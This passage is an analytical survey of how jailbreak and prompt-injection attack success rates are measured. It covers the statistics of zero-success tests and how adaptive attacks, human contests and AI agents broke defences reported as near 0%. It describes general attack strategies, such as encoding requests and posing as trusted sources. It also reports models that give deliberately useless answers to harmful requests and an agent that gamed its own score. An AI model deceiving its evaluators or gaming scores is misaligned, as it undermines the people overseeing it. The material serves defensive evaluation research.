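Small changes in an answer's style can also lead a judge to miss harmful content. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that the share of harmful answers a judge missed rose by up to 24 percentage points when they changed the style of the answers. When they altered the answers to fool the judges, some judges classified every harmful answer as safe.

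### Harmful requests that were harmless

Even if a judge detects compliance perfectly, the attack success rate will be misleading when complying does no harm. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu et al., 2024) used 160 requests, many of them innocuous, and models answered 31% to 52% of them without a jailbreak. It reports a 100% success rate for its most effective jailbreak on two models, so some of those successes must have been answers to questions that the models had no reason to refuse.

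Suppose 40 of the 100 requests on a list are harmless. A model that answers those 40 and refuses the other 60 handles every request correctly, but its ASR is 40%. It could only reach 0% by refusing the harmless requests too, so lowering the rate would make the product worse without making it safer.

Other lists have different faults. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a widely used list, asked for instructions for making a bomb, so a model's weakness or strength on that topic counts 24 times. Another collection included a question about whether the user's symptoms meant cancer, without saying what the symptoms were. For StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues kept only requests that the leading models of the time refused when asked plainly. Any tester can try the plain requests first with little effort, and a high success rate at that stage is a reason to read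 the list before blaming the model.

### When the answer is willing but useless

One jailbreak translates requests into Scots Gaelic. Its inventors reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 and gave an example that seemed to show the start of bomb-making instructions. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, the full answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" tested whether jailbreaks make models less capable as well as more willing to answer harmful requests. To separate the two effects, the researchers applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model whose makers had removed its safety training. Dolphin answers harmful requests anyway, so any drop in the quality of its answers had to come from a loss of ability. The jailbreaks that worked best at stopping other models from refusing tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. They also tended to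 lower GPT-4o's score on ordinary exam questions.

This did not prove that the models were safe. Most of the 37 jailbreaks worked poorly, but an attacker needs only one that works. When the team took the best jailbreak for each request, the average score was between 0.95 and 0.99 on all three of the safety-trained models they tested.

Harmful answers are hard to mark, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used questions with known answers. They trained or instructed models to refuse mathematics or biology questions, broke the refusals with eight kinds of jailbreak, and checked whether the answers were correct. The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's normal accuracy that the attacker loses:

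$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{normal accuracy}}$$

The second accuracy counts only the questions the jailbroken model answered, so refusals do not affect it. The tax ranged from almost nothing to about 90%. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 94% of a set of school mathematics problems, so with a 91% tax it would get only about 8% right.

The tax had no clear relation to the success rate. In one experiment, the researchers reworded mathematics problems to sound criminal, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training made it refuse them. Two jailbreaks got answers more than 99% of the time, while accuracy fell by as much as 26%, depending on the jailbreak. A decision maker therefore can't tell from an ASR near 100% whether the attacker got the model's full ability or a damaged version of it.

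### The tax on stronger models

Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced the accuracy of larger models no less than that of smaller ones, at least among three sizes of Llama 3.1. This has not held in Anthropic's tests of its own, later models, so developers cannot count on jailbreaks to spoil many of the answers they unlock.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models and tested them on five sets of biology and other science questions. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its normal performance on average, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. The strongest attack reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%. On all five sets, jailbroken Opus 4.6 still did better on average than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak, so an attacker may get better answers by jailbreaking a strong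 model than by using a weaker one without a jailbreak.

The choice of attacks may explain part of the disagreement with the earlier study. Most of the 28 jailbreaks disguise the request in a code that a strong model can read but a weak one may not. The attacks that reduced answer quality the most in the earlier study use another model to rewrite the request, and a more capable target can't recover information lost in the rewriting. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might.

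Some loss remained, and it was larger for questions that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary test on a longer task, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals lost 40% on average. All the models came from one company, and most of the jailbreaks no longer get past its filters. Even so, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on this loss in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This seems right, particularly because Anthropic has since released stronger models.

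Their method could overstate what an attacker gets, because it used harmless questions as a stand-in for harmful ones and so would miss cases where a model spoils only its answers to harmful questions. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* describes models that respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but are subtly wrong or useless in practice. More capable models were better at this. Without specialist knowledge, a judge may count such an answer as a success, and an attacker may believe it. But the behaviour varied unpredictably, even between models of the same family, so it would be a poor safeguard.

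### What could the attacker have found elsewhere?

An accurate, complete answer on a harmful subject can still give the attacker no uplift, meaning no more ability to do harm than they could get by other available means. A judge given only the request and the answer can't assess uplift, because it depends on what else the attacker could have read, bought or asked for.

Souly and colleagues chose the StrongREJECT requests so that anyone with internet access could write a good answer within an hour. This made the answers easy to mark and safe to publish. But a model could give excellent answers to every request, score 100%, and still save a competent attacker only about an hour per request. The saving might matter more to someone who could not have done the research alone, or who needed thousands of answers.

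Nikolić and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether an attacker could have got the same help from an internet search. To find out, a tester has to compare what people can do with the jailbroken model against what similar people can do without it.

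## What can zero successes in a finite test rule out?

Suppose a tester makes one try at each of 50 harmful goals, and none succeeds. The true success rate, α, may be zero, but it may also be 2%, since a model with that rate has a 36% chance of producing the same result. A rate of 20% is very unlikely, because it would produce 50 failures in a row only about once in 70,000 tests. A test with no successes can therefore rule out high rates but not low ones, and the more tries it includes, the lower the rates it can rule out.

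To find the line, recall that *n* independent tries all fail with probability (1 − α)^n. By convention, statisticians reject any α that would make the observed result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − α)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for α gives the 95% upper bound:

$$\alpha_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is close to 3/*n* for *n* above about 30. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues advised surgeons to remember the rule when reading about any operation with no recorded complications.

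| Result | Exact 95% bound on α | 3/*n* | Chance of this result if α is really 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 5.8% | 6% | 95% |
| 0 of 300 | 1.0% | 1% | 74% |
| 0 of 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% |

The 95% describes how reliable the method is over repeated tests. If α were above 5.8%, fewer than one test in 20 would produce zero successes in 50 attempts. How probable it is that α is below 5.8% also depends on what else the reader knows about the model.

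Some reports would give an upper limit of 7.1% for 0 of 50, because they use a two-sided interval that allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The familiar margin-of-error formula doesn't work here, because the margin shrinks to zero when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. Monteuuis and colleagues instead use the Wilson interval, which remains valid at both of those rates.

Zero successes are weaker evidence against rare harms than against common ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that zero successes on AdvBench's 520 requests put an upper bound of 0.57% on the true attack success rate. A model with a true rate of 1% would almost never show zero successes on AdvBench, but a model with a rate of 0.1% would do so 59% of the time. Reducing that 59% to 5% takes about 3,000 requests. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, concludes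 that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

A judge that misses real successes raises the upper bound on the true success rate. If it misses half of them, the bound from 0 successes in 300 attempts is 2% instead of 1%.

### Fifty requests to DeepSeek R1

Early in 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested DeepSeek R1, a newly released reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They picked 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public list of 400, and used software to search for a jailbreak for each. The software found one every time, so the ASR was 100%.

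The same method gives a lower bound when every try succeeds. The probability of 50 successes in 50 tries is α^50, so the 95% lower bound on α is 0.05^(1/50), or 94%. The software could fail on up to 21 of HarmBench's 400 requests, and a random sample of 50 would still have a better than 5% chance of including none of them.

Fifty requests were enough to support a claim about this list and this software. The assessment cost less than $50, so an attacker with the same software could expect R1 to comply with almost any HarmBench request for about a dollar.

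The sample was too small to support claims about individual categories of harm or to rank R1 last. It covered six categories, with about eight requests in each on average, and eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true rate of 69%. SecurityWeek reported that R1 was the only one of six models at 100%, but Futurism reported that Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 96%, or 48 of 50. If the two models were equally weak and the software failed twice in their 100 results, both failures would fall on the same model about half the time.

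Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives attack success rates of 26% for OpenAI's o1 and 36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chance can't explain the gap between those rates and DeepSeek's 100%, although it could easily explain the ten points between o1 and Claude. The gap shows that o1 and Claude resisted the attack software better than DeepSeek did. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that such comparisons often fail to support the broader claim that one model is safer overall than another.

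Cisco's team suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods may have compromised R1's safety. The test could not show that, and the 96% attack success rate for Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on a conventional budget, is evidence against it. The test also did not measure how useful the answers were, because it counted an affirmative answer from R1 as a successful jailbreak. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's later study of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did examine this. It reports that attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain and that the jailbroken model kept nearly all of its normal ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

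### When 3,000 attempts are worth 30

The formula assumes independent attempts, but red-team attempts are often far from independent. Testers tend to produce thousands of prompts by applying a modest number of methods to many requests, and a method that fails once against a model will often fail every time. Suppose 3,000 attempts come from 30 methods, each used 100 times, and each method either always succeeds or always fails. The test then has only 30 independent results, so the bound is 9.5% (*n* = 30) instead of the 0.1% that 3,000 independent attempts would give.

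Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Kaur borrows a correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of attempts by a "design effect":

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here *m* is the number of attempts per family and ρ is the correlation between attempts in the same family, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always the same result). For 3,000 attempts in 30 families, it gives:

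| Correlation ρ | Effective number of tries | 95% bound after zero successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 1,508 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 275 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

Even a weak correlation of 0.1 makes the bound about ten times worse. Kaur treats this correction as a first approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly for published bounds. A tester cannot estimate ρ from a test with no successes, because identical results don't show which attempts tend to succeed or fail together. The tester has to estimate it from earlier tests in which some attacks worked, or assume the worst case.

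Repeated runs of one prompt raise the same problem. Monteuuis and colleagues calculate their intervals from 5,000 results, five runs for each of 1,000 prompts. If the five runs of each prompt always agreed, 0 successes out of 5,000 would justify a bound of 0.3%, not 0.06%.

Whether the numerator and denominator count the same thing also matters. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported harmful behaviour on four of 328 prompts. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But the testers collected five answers to each prompt, and the card does not give the number of harmful answers out of 1,640. That missing figure matters more to users, because they receive answers.

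The number of independent trials falls further when attackers learn as they go. Kaur counts an expert's 100 messages, each adapted to the last reply, as one trial, not 100. One failed campaign gives an upper bound of 95% on the success rate, and five independent failed campaigns give 45%. Readers of a report that cites red-team hours without a universal jailbreak should therefore ask how many separate campaigns those hours included.

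### Trials that resemble the wrong attackers

The bound from 0 successes in 3,000 trials holds only for the distribution the trials came from, so it doesn't limit the success rate of future attackers whom the trials don't represent. If a model gives harmful answers only to a kind of input the test left out, and real attackers send mostly that kind, the test can show 0% while the attackers succeed nearly every time.

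Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark requests resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the benchmarks are supposed to imitate attackers, not ordinary users. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with instead.

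To test a model on ordinary use, a developer can sample real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying past conversations and replacing the old model's answers with a new model's. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations, and its predictions of how often undesired behaviours would occur after release were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The method can't measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. OpenAI also warns that past traffic may not match how people use a more capable model, and it still uses red teaming for rare and severe risks.

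The rule of three also fails if a developer patches each successful attack and reruns the same list until the success rate is 0%, because the developer chose the patches using that list's results.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A request that the model would answer once in 100 tries and one it would answer once in a trillion can both produce a count of zero. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use that difference in probability to forecast failures across more queries than they test. They estimate each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour, and examine how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries increases.

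The raw probabilities are hard to extrapolate, so the researchers convert each probability *p* into a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar maxima, suggests that the highest scores should follow a simple pattern. If ψ_n is the score that only one query in *n* exceeds, then for large *n*

$$\log(1/n) = a\,\psi_n + b$$

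The constants *a* and *b* come from fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. Each tenfold increase in queries then adds the same amount to the top score. In this hypothetical example, the amount is 0.5:

| Number of queries | Top score | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −2.5 | 0.0005% |
| 1,000 (measured) | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.5 | 1.1% |
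| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 6.6% |

A tester who collected one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would very probably see no failures, but the forecast still predicts a query that causes a failure about once in 15 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, using automatically written queries that sought dangerous information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is a wide margin, but a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores did worse, and it underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. The researchers had similar success forecasting which developer instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions.

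Most of the misuse forecasts concerned the probability of one particular harmful text, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. The forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and a fit to ten points is sensitive to which queries are in the sample. The method also assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and that attackers do not adapt. It can therefore help estimate risk at a larger scale, but it does not correct for unrepresentative trials.

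In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) replace the single harmful text with a judge's verdict on whole answers. Finding rare harmful answers by sampling from the original model would take a lot of samples, so they sample from an altered copy that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. If the original is 1,000 times less likely than the copy to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a success. This method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's weights.

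Their results show how much a test can miss when it takes only one answer per request. With no jailbreak, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 requests when the researchers took one answer to each, and to 74% when they took 10,000. Errors by the judge may account for some of the rise, since a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 answers would wrongly flag 63% of requests. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording could change the risk enormously, so finding no harmful answers to one wording is poor evidence about another. In one case, rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in seven million to one in 700.

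Testers without access to the weights can estimate the probability of a rare event by breaking it into stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) first find the most severe responses, for example the top tenth. They then try similar prompts to those that produced them, select the most severe tenth of the new responses, and repeat. Three such stages correspond to a probability of one in 1,000. Some estimates needed as few as 200 queries. The study looked at excessively long and repetitive answers, which vary in severity, and the method may not work as well when nearly every response is a flat refusal. Eshra and colleagues also generate their prompts artificially, and they caution that their probabilities are for comparing models under fixed conditions, not for estimating how often a behaviour occurs in real use.

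### How long would testing have to last?

Software engineers ran into these limits decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours in an airliner's systems. Suppose a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and the observer knows nothing else about it. On their analysis, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is

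$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

When *t* equals *t*₀, this is one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of a failure in the next 1,000. To have an even chance of a billion more hours without a failure, the observer would need to have already seen a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years.

If we initially treat every value of the attack success rate α as equally likely, then after *n* failed attempts the chance that the next *n* will also fail is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), or just over half. A red team that has made 3,000 representative attempts without success should therefore expect roughly even odds that at least one of the next 3,000 will succeed.

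Finding and fixing faults during testing has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so failure-free hours before the fix are not fully reliable evidence about the system after it.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their earlier paper. They thought its basic message still held, but denied having set any fixed numerical limit. Faster computers had made much longer tests possible, and doubts about the test itself then became more important, including doubts about whatever decides if the system has failed, which in red teaming is the judge.

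### Adding what was known before the test

Testers usually know something about α before the test. Bayesian statistics expresses this knowledge as a prior, which describes how plausible each value of α is, and updates it with the results. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that real prior information is especially valuable when a test has no successes, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". After 0 successes in 50 attempts, two standard priors meant to express ignorance give different average estimates for α, 1.9% and 1.0%.

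Always using the upper bound can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose model A has 0 successes in 50 tries and model B has 100 in 3,000. The upper bound is 5.8% for A and about 3.9% for B, so a cautious buyer who compares bounds would choose B. But A probably has the lower rate, and B's bound is lower mainly because its testers ran more tries.

Results from an earlier version of a model can make a small test more informative. If 950 attacks failed against the old version and 50 failed against the new one, and the changes between versions don't affect safety, the tester can pool the results and claim an upper bound of 0.3% on the attack success rate. Giving each old result half weight raises the bound to 0.6%. In both cases, most of the evidence comes from the old version, so the bound's validity depends on how similar the two versions are.

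Littlewood and Strigini accept this reasoning but doubt that it can support claims far beyond what the test itself shows. They asked what an observer would have to believe before testing to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a system had an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer already had to put that chance at 46%, so the test raised it by only four percentage points. A good record with similar products would help, but they thought that even several kinds of such evidence together would fall well short of the most demanding requirements.

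Kaur's calculations show when a test with zero successes should change someone's mind. If someone thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%, zero successes in 520 independent requests lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 7%. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers it only to 44%.

A skilled red team can provide strong evidence from far fewer trials. Suppose its campaigns break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign then lowers the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to 10%. In the case where the candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same reduction would take about 4,400 clean results from a fixed list. But to know that its campaigns break 90% of unsafe models, the team has to try them on models it already knows to be unsafe. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models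 but almost never report how often the attacks on them succeed.

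## Why do defences that report almost 0% fail against attackers who adapt?

An upper bound from a test with no successful attacks applies only to attacks like the ones tested, and a capable attacker will look for different ones. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack to defeat it. Developers have mostly tested their defences against easier, static attack sets, which are fixed lists of attacks written before the defence existed or without regard to it. Many defences have kept the attack success rate close to 0% on such lists and then failed nearly every time against adaptive attacks.

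### The precedent in image recognition

Researchers had already seen this pattern in programs that classify images. An adversarial example is a picture altered so slightly that people don't notice, but the program mislabels it. Developers published many defences, and other researchers kept breaking them. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods of detecting adversarial examples. A year later, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner explained why many other defences had looked strong. Those defences disrupted the calculation that standard attacks use to choose which pixels to change. The attacks then failed, but adversarial examples still existed, and modified attacks could find them.

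Guidelines published in 2019 asked developers to attack their own defences with methods designed to break them. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and co-authors broke 13 more published defences, even though the developers had tried to test them adaptively.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that testing has become worse since researchers turned to language models. Most developers now reuse a fixed list of old attacks, or run a general-purpose attack program on a small budget without adjusting it to the defence.

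### Twelve defences, attacked again

The 14 researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tried to break 12 recent defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. They considered attackers who could see the model's internal workings, attackers who could see its outputs and the probabilities behind them, and attackers who could see only its outputs. They assumed that all three had plenty of computing power.

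The team used four kinds of attacker. Gradient methods use the model's internals to calculate which change to a text would help the attack most. The team found these unreliable on language models and used them against only one defence. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for attempts that come closer to success. Search methods have a language model propose variations on the most promising attempts so far. The team's search could query the target up to 800 times per scenario. The team also recruited human attackers through a public contest. All four kinds use the result of each attempt to choose the next.

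The defences fell into four kinds. Prompting defences add instructions or markers to what the model reads, to keep it on the user's task. Training defences teach the model to resist examples of attacks. Filters are separate models that try to spot attacks in the input or output. The last kind relies on a secret. Data Sentinel checks whether suspicious text stops a model from following a hidden test instruction, and MELON runs the agent a second time on a different task to see whether it still takes the same actions.

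| Kind | Defence | ASR, fixed or weak attacks | ASR, adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | 0% | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | 8% | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | 62% | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI | 15% | 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | 26% | 94% |
| Filter | PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
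| Filter | Model Armor | 28% | 90% |
| Secret | Data Sentinel | 0% | 80% |
| Secret | MELON | 0% | 89% |

Most of the developers originally reported rates near zero. Several figures in the third column are higher, apparently because Nasr and colleagues reran a fixed attack on a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The programmer Simon Willison transcribed the paper's chart of these rates in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). His version has 0% for Model Armor under the fixed attack, but the paper's detailed results have 28%.

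The rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the team tested each one roughly as its developer had, and those tests differ. For example, Data Sentinel's 80% is the accuracy with which the hijacked model did the attacker's task. An undefended model does the task about as accurately, so the defence in effect failed completely.

An automated attacker can also exploit the judge instead of the defence. While attacking StruQ, the reinforcement learning attacker learned to raise its score through a known quirk of language models unrelated to the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all the successful attacks by hand, so judge error is unlikely to explain the high success rates.

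### When the fixed attack already fails without a defence

The results for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini show how little a 0% success rate for a static attack can reveal about a defence. The team tested the model with no defence and with each of seven defences, using the same fixed prompt injection and the same adaptive search each time.

| Defence on GPT-5 Mini | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, adaptive search |
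|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 0% | 47% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 0% | 56% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 0% | 69% |
| MELON | 0% | 71% |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 0% | 81% |

The fixed attack has a 0% success rate against GPT-5 Mini even without a defence. A developer who tested any of these defences on that model with that attack could truthfully report 0%, though the defence may have contributed nothing. Testers can catch this by first running the attack without the defence.

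In the adaptive column, the attack success rate on this model fell from 75% to 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues play down this improvement and conclude that prompting defences make a system no more robust. With only 80 test cases, a gap of six points could easily be chance, but 28 points is harder to dismiss. Some of the drop may still be luck, since the search results vary a lot from run to run. Nasr and colleagues also believe that a bigger budget would produce a high rate against GPT-5 Mini too. This is a forecast, but the one-shot and best-of-K figures for other systems make it reasonable.

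### Who chooses last

The title of the paper refers to the order in which the two sides choose. A developer can look at the known attacks before designing a defence, and an attacker can look at the defence before designing an attack. Write α(*a*, *D*) for the probability that attack *a* succeeds against defence *D*. Let *S* be the fixed list of attacks and *A* every attack that the threat model allows. The two kinds of test then estimate different quantities:

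$$\text{static rate}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{a\in S}\alpha(a,D) \qquad \text{adaptive rate}=\max_{a\in A}\alpha(a,D)$$

The static rate is an average over *S*, a list of attacks that the developer could see. The adaptive rate is the success rate of the best attack in *A*, the set of available attacks, and an attacker who picks a different attack for each goal can do better. A developer can bring the static rate to zero by blocking every attack in *S* without necessarily lowering the adaptive rate. A real red team can search only part of *A*, so the rate it measures is at best a lower limit on the adaptive rate. This is why Nasr and colleagues say that a test that finds no successful attack has only failed to show that the defence is broken.

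Suppose 1,000 different attacks work on an undefended model, and a developer trains a defence on 100 of them. The defence blocks all 100. It also blocks 810 of the other 900, because many of them resemble the first 100, so it stops 91% of the attacks overall. Testing it on the original 100 gives an ASR of 0%. But an attacker who tries the other 900 at random has a 10% chance of success each time, and a 99% chance of getting through within 44 tries. An attacker who learns from the system's responses will usually need fewer.

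Repeating the same attack, as in CAISI's hijacking tests, is a weaker threat than adapting. If the system always blocks that attack, repeating it achieves nothing, but an adaptive attacker switches to another.

Attackers got past the 12 defences in different ways. The models with training defences had learned to resist particular examples, and the attacker often succeeded by posing as a source the model trusted. Adding a prompting defence did not measurably change which types of attack worked. The filters had learned what known attacks look like, but many successful injections looked like ordinary office messages. A filter strict enough to catch those would also stop real office messages. Two of the filters, Protect AI and PIGuard, already had this problem, and with either one in place, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of legitimate tasks, down from 74%.

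MELON gives the clearest measure of how much knowing the defence helps an attacker. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios by trial and error, without a description of how MELON works. With the published description, it soon found a kind of injection that MELON's second run did not reveal, and the success rate rose 19 points to 95%.

Image classifiers are a partial exception. Developers achieved some real robustness by searching for new adversarial examples throughout training, so that the model always trained on attacks designed against its current version, but this protected only against the types of attack included in the search.

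### Five hundred people and one search program

More than 500 people entered the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes. Each of the 40 challenges, which covered ten models and five defences, was beaten by at least one entrant. The organisers did not tell entrants which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence, but entrants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions and try again as often as they liked.

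On the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the automated search attempted, the contestants broke 100% and the search broke 69%. Nasr and colleagues take this as a sign that developers still need human red teams. That seems right, but the comparison overstates the human advantage. A scenario counted as broken if any contestant succeeded, and in some scenarios hundreds of people tried, while the search got a single run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

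The share of individual submissions that worked was far lower. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. The defence clearly made a typical attempt less likely to succeed, but the scenario still counts towards the 100%. In another scenario, 23.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded with PromptGuard and 9.3% without it. A filter is unlikely to help an attacker, so the difference probably reflects who tried each version and what they had already learned. Submission rates from an open contest are therefore a poor way to compare defences.

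### The same gap in other tests

Earlier work found a similar gap with jailbreaks. In 2024, Li, Han and colleagues paid experienced red teamers to attack four defences through an ordinary chat window (*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*). Up to three people worked separately on each of 240 harmful requests. Each person had 30 minutes per request, and successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average. Against the LAT defence, people succeeded on 75% of requests, while the best of six automated attacks succeeded on 5.8% and all six together on 10%. People had a 70% success rate against Cygnet, a commercial defence whose developers had reported 0% for every automated attack.

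The people in this study could hold a conversation, while the automated attacks had to succeed with a single message, so part of the gap comes from a broader threat model. Li and colleagues urge caution in comparing the two. But real users hold conversations too, so a test limited to single messages misses an obvious route of attack. Cygnet also looked safer than RR, the training method behind Circuit Breakers, under automated attacks, but people succeeded more often against Cygnet (70%) than against RR (52%).

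Three tests of Circuit Breakers on HarmBench requests gave different attack success rates. Six automated attacks together reached 8%, people with half an hour reached 52%, and a reinforcement learning attacker built by Nasr and colleagues reached 100%. The set-ups also differed in other ways, but the rate rose each time the attacker had more freedom to adapt.

*JailbreakRadar* shows how a defence can reduce an attack's success rate to 0% when the attack stays the same. Its strongest jailbreak succeeded on 100% of requests to DeepSeek-V3 and 87% on average across nine models. An early version of the PromptGuard filter cut its success rate to 0%. This jailbreak starts from a human-written template, so its messages resemble one another and are easy to recognise. Another method writes new, more natural text for each request, and the same filter only reduced its success rate from 65% to 59%. With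 eight defences running at once, the template attacks had success rates at or near 0%, but the second method still succeeded 19% of the time. Neither attack had changed in response to the filters. The test's innocuous requests inflate all the starting rates, but the contrast between the two methods does not depend on them.

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) redesigned their prompt injection attack for each of eight defences, and it succeeded more than half the time against every one. Even with no defence, an agent built on Llama 3 8B had obeyed only 9% of the original injections, so the low rates for the defended agent had partly reflected weak attacks. The Protect AI filter, one of the eight defences, caught 61% of the original injections but between 1% and 10% of the redesigned ones. The models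 were small, and the attackers had full access to their internals.

### AI agents that design attacks

Adaptive testing used to need experts with time to spare, which is partly why developers skipped it. *Claudini* (2026) describes a way to automate much of the work. The researchers gave AI coding agents a library of more than 30 published attack algorithms, their past results, and a program that ran each new algorithm with a fixed amount of computing and scored it. The agents then wrote and tested new versions in a loop, largely without human help. They designed the algorithms that search for attacks and did not write the attacks themselves.

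One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that developers can use as a filter. The test used 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that the agent had not seen. The best published algorithm got 19 of them past the filter (48%), and the best of the agent's own algorithms got 32 past it (80%). A second, independent run reached 75%. Picking the best of many versions by their results on the same 40 requests slightly inflates the winner's rate, but the researchers picked the best published algorithm the same way. The model behind the filter may also still refuse a request that gets past it.

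The other target was MetaSecAlign, one of the 12 defences above. The agents developed their algorithms on three unrelated models, using a meaningless practice task. The best algorithm then succeeded in all 50 test cases, while the best published algorithm succeeded in 82% after careful tuning. Success meant making the model output one harmless word, which is much easier to score than data theft and perhaps easier to achieve.

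The agents mostly combined and tuned existing methods, and they did much worse when they started with only one algorithm from the library. Late in one run, an agent began to game its score with tricks that did not help on new requests. Still, a developer who had tried every published algorithm on the OpenAI filter would have reported a rate below 50%, which is much too low. The researchers want new defences to survive at least this kind of attack before anyone believes they are robust. The main agent was Claude Opus 4.6, and stronger models are now available, so 80% is better read as a lower bound than as an estimate of what such agents can do today.

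### Is an attacker like this realistic?

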